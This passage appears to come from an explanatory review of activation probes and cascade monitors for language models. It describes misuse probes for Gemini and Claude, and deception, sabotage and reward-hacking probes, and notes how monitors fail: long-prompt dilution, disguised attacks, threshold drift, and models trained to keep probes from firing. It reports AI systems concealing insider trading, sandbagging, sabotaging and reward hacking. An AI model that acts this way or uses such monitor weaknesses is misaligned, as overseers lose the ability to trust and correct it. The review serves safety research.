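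McKenzie and colleagues tested such a combination, called a cascade. The probe scored every conversation, and a language model also scored those where the probe was least certain. With one 8-billion-parameter language model, the cascade performed as well as that model did alone, while running it on only 40% of the conversations.

Some of the probe's errors came from single words. It flagged a message about fetching a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not the same message without the word "emergency". Training the probe on as few as 32 labelled examples from its deployment setting improved its scores. With more examples, it outperformed the 70-billion-parameter monitor.

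### Gemini and very long prompts

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). These requests are hard to detect because they resemble legitimate security work. Google drew on the findings for probes it now runs on public versions of Gemini.

The researchers trained mainly on short prompts, but users can paste in entire code repositories. The harmless long prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers built the long attacks similarly, by adding a harmful request to a large amount of code.

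The simplest design scores each token's activation $x_j$ and averages over all $n$ tokens:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

This probe missed 99% of the long attacks because it averaged scores over all tokens, and the harmless tokens far outnumbered the harmful ones. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 10 each and all others score −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is 4.5, but in a prompt of a million tokens, it is −0.999.

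An attention probe learns which tokens to emphasise. It first passes each activation through a small MLP to get $y_j$. Each of its heads $h$ then has one learned vector, $q_h$, that sets a token's weight and another, $v_h$, that sets its score:

$$f_{\text{attn}} = \sum_h \frac{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}\, (v_h \cdot y_j)}{\sum_j e^{q_h \cdot y_j}}$$

This probe still missed 88% of the long attacks. If 20 harmful tokens each get a weight of $e^8$ (about 2,981) and every other token gets a weight of 1, the harmful tokens have 98% of the total weight when there are 1,000 other tokens, but less than 6% when there are a million.

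One solution is to take the highest score for each head instead of an average, a design the researchers call MultiMax:

$$f_{\text{MultiMax}} = \sum_h \max_j\, (v_h \cdot y_j)$$

Harmless tokens can no longer dilute the score, and a version trained this way missed only 0.4% of the long attacks. However, it raised false alarms on 7.8% of the long harmless prompts, because a single stray high score is more likely among a million tokens.

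The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and then takes the highest one. For a single head,

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}\, (v \cdot y_j)}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} e^{q \cdot y_j}}, \qquad f = \max_t\, \bar{v}_t$$

With equal weights, one stray token that scores 10 among nine that score −1 gives an average of 0.1, while ten harmful tokens in a row that each score 10 give an average of 10. This probe missed 3.0% of the long attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2% of the long harmless prompts.

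The table compares it with other designs and with prompted language models. The last attack column covers harmful requests that Gemini had rewritten as stories. AlphaEvolve, a system that uses a language model to revise a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions, tried about 2,500 probe designs. The two that the researchers examined both used something like MultiMax.

| Classifier | False alarms, short coding prompts | False alarms, long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed disguised attacks | Weighted error |
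|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| AlphaEvolve's final design | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 27.6% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |
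| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% | 33.9% | 2.21% |

The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. The paper's text says one probe outperformed every language model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash has the lowest weighted error in the paper's own results. The error bars are wide, so the safer conclusion is that the best probes come close to Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Every classifier in the table missed at least a fifth of the disguised attacks.

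Training on long prompts also works. An attention probe trained that way had a weighted error of 2.38%, but training it took 22 times as many resources.

### Consulting a larger model on uncertain cases

The Gemini cascade has two thresholds, $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$. With $s$ as the probe's score, its verdict is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

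When the cascade sent 8% of the prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, it had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The probe needs almost no computation, so the cascade uses less than a tenth of the computation needed to run Flash on every prompt. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can outperform Flash with about one-fiftieth of the computation.

The probe can improve on Flash's results despite being the weaker classifier, because the two make different mistakes. When the probe's score is extreme, it is sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The advantage over Flash is uncertain because the error bars of most settings overlap, but the saving in computation is much clearer.

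### Anthropic's classifiers

In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, tested probes for requests about biological weapons. Their best probe design without extra text in the prompt kept a moving average of the token scores $s_t$ and used its highest value:

$$e_t = 0.5\, s_t + 0.5\, e_{t-1}, \qquad f = \max_t\, e_t$$

The probe performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Using it as the first stage of a cascade reduced the computation to less than a tenth without a significant loss of performance. However, on Gemini's much longer prompts, a linear probe with a moving average falsely flagged 13.6% of the harmless ones.

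The same study tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. The copy shares the earlier layers' activations with the production model but has its own weights. The researchers preferred this to training the production model to classify requests, which could have affected its other abilities.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a later system that monitors replies as Claude writes them. This makes the probe harder to train, because it has to score every token while the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two conversations begin with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 0.5 probability of harm throughout the shared opening.

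To avoid this, Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over 16 tokens to get $\bar{z}_t$, then weight the loss at each position by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}}}$$

Positions where the probe confidently predicts "harmless" then get little weight, so the probe can score the opening low in both conversations. A confident false alarm gets a large weight. This suits a live system, where a single alarm stops the rest of the reply.

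In the full system, a linear probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The researchers tested the system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, where a system scores real requests without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal. The first generation of these classifiers had refused 0.38%.

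Most escalated exchanges were therefore acceptable, and a probe that refused everything it flagged would have been far too strict. The cascade used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.

### Deception and reward hacking

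A careful reader can usually spot misuse in the text. Probes could be more valuable for detecting what the text doesn't show, such as whether the model is lying.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained several kinds of probe on Llama 3.3 70B and tested them on cases where the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. Bajwa and Poesio report that logistic regression was best at telling deceptive responses from unrelated transcripts. Shire and Kim (2026) report in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that AUROC against control responses was above 0.998, and that on one dataset a threshold with a 1% false alarm rate missed only 4% of the deceptive responses. Honest answers given under the same pressure to deceive may be harder to distinguish from deceptive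 ones than unrelated text is.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, half containing a statement that contradicted something earlier in the same text. They tested the probes on AI agents that carried out a hidden task alongside the one the user had requested. After each action, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark for such sabotage, the probes' AUROC was 98.7%, compared with 97.7% for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions.

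The difference was larger at a 1% false alarm rate. On the biggest Qwen model, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. However, the researchers set each threshold on the test data, so the detection rates are somewhat optimistic for every method. Commercial models made poor monitors in this comparison because their providers blocked many requests.

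In another experiment, two models gave the same denial of a hidden goal. The denial was true for one model and false for the other, so no one could tell from the text which was lying. A probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 99.5%, and at the chosen threshold it caught 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms.

However, probes may not be necessary for this kind of signal. Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked the models whether they had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers. Across eight models with hidden goals, this method had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. It needs the model's probabilities but not its activations.

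A deception probe can also have a high AUROC but detect few cases at a low false-alarm rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false-alarm rate but only 18.9% at 1%. Gemini wrote the transcripts, and the probe used activations from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, that processed them afterwards. The probe had no access to Gemini's activations, so it was detecting signs of deception in the transcripts.

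Reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task as intended, is much more common than misuse. In Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), it occurred in 50% to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. In some runs, models copied solutions from memory when told to solve the problem independently. The researchers took a difference of means on simple code examples and found a direction that accompanied reward hacking. Ordinary texts about cheating and gaming a measure also strongly activated this direction.

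Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that a language model missed when reading the written reasoning. False alarms are less of a problem here because reward hacking is so common. If half of all runs involved it, a probe that caught 43% of those runs and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce alarms that were correct about 98% of the time. In the earlier example, where one conversation in 1,000 was high-stakes, the same rates made only 4% of alarms correct.

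### From a score to an alarm

AUROC averages over every threshold, but an operator has to choose one. Gao fixed the threshold in advance to meet a maximum false-alarm rate, then tested it on new cases. The table compares monitors that use only the visible text with monitors that also use activations.

| What the monitor predicts | Input | AUROC | Caught, 5% limit | Caught, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
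| Whether a conversation is high-stakes | Text | 0.940 | 37.8% | 66.6% |
| | Text and activations | 0.957 | 64.2% | 74.2% |
| Whether the model will refuse | Text | 0.899 | 61.3% | 74.1% |
| | Text and activations | 0.935 | 71.9% | 78.2% |
| Whether an agent will obey a planted instruction | Text | 0.786 | 5.3% | 57.9% |
| | Text and activations | 0.799 | 2.6% | 57.9% |

On the agent task, a probe on average activations reached an AUROC of 0.922 when scored on individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. The thresholds also failed to hold on new cases, where the monitors in the last two rows each raised false alarms on 20% of the safe cases, despite an intended limit of 10%.

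False alarms accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. If each check has a false-alarm rate of $p$ and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each check has a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% after ten checks. At 1%, an agent that takes 20 harmless steps still has an 18% chance of setting off an alarm.

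A reliable threshold also needs enough harmless examples. If a researcher sets the threshold at the highest score among $m$ harmless examples, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 5% only if all $m$ fall in the lowest 95% of scores, which has a probability of $0.95^m$. Bringing that probability below 5% takes at least 59 examples. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as separate examples. A fourth experiment, on an agent that used a web browser, had only 23, so Gao set no threshold.

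### Thresholds after a model update

A developer may update a model but keep the old probe. Shire and Kim examined 16 updates to public models, using probes with thresholds set for 1% false alarms on the old version. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in one it fell by half or more. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in those 11 comparisons.

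This can happen if an update raises the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts. Their order stays the same, so AUROC does too, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold. If the harmless scores followed a normal distribution, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations would raise the false positive rate from 1% to 15%.

An operator who has kept a set of harmless prompts can correct the false-alarm rate by running them through the new model and resetting the probe's threshold. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine cases of the study's first phase. It needs no new labels, but checking how many harmful prompts the probe still catches does require labelled examples.

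### What activations add to the visible text

The data processing inequality also limits monitors. As Gao points out, a fixed model's activations contain no information that isn't already in its full input. The experiment on the two models that gave the same denial is consistent with this. Their weights differed, so the same text led to different activations, and the text alone didn't reveal which model had produced it.

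Activations can still make the information easier to use. In Gao's tests, using them substantially improved detection of high-stakes conversations and refusals at the 5% limit. But the text monitor for high-stakes conversations relied on simple features of the wording, and a capable language model would be harder to beat.

Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) asked in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* whether monitors need activations from the original run. In one task, the user hinted at the answer before the model judged whether someone had behaved badly. The monitor had to tell whether the hint had changed the model's judgement. Some monitors used the original activations, while others used activations from the same model processing an altered transcript.

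On this task, the original activations gave AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models. Replaying the same words with a different system prompt gave 0.95 to 0.97, and paraphrasing the user's text lowered this to 0.87 to 0.91. Across both tasks, the original activations beat the best altered version by at most 0.014. This advantage was larger for conversations where paraphrasing changed the model's behaviour, which is where the exact run should matter most.

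Rerunning the same model on the text therefore recovered most of the signal. The main advantage of using the original activations is often that it saves the compute needed for a second run.

### When a reading has consequences

A probe that only records scores reads activations without changing them, so the model's output stays the same apart from possible rounding differences. In *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), Hollinsworth and colleagues add a question for the probe. If the question stayed in the conversation, it could affect the model's later tokens, so the model processes it on a separate branch that starts from the stored results for the conversation. The probe reads the activation once, and the software then discards the branch.

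If a system acts on a probe's score by blocking a reply or sending the request to another model, the user gets different text, but the monitored model's weights and the activations the probe scored don't change. Later turns can also be affected, because a refusal becomes part of the input for the next turn. Blocking an agent's action can also change the files or web pages it later works with.

An accurate monitor doesn't guarantee useful interventions. Gao cites one with an AUROC of 0.94 whose interventions could make an agent less successful. Developers therefore have to measure how well the probe ranks cases and also compare the agent's performance on complete tasks with and without the intervention.

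Developers change the model when they use probe scores in training, for example by rewarding it for low scores. Goodfire also proposes using its probes to find and repair tasks that encourage reward hacking before training continues. The model then trains on different tasks and ends up with different weights, even though no gradient passes through the probe. Studies that Shire and Kim review show that training can teach a model to keep a probe from firing, which makes a low score weaker evidence of good behaviour.
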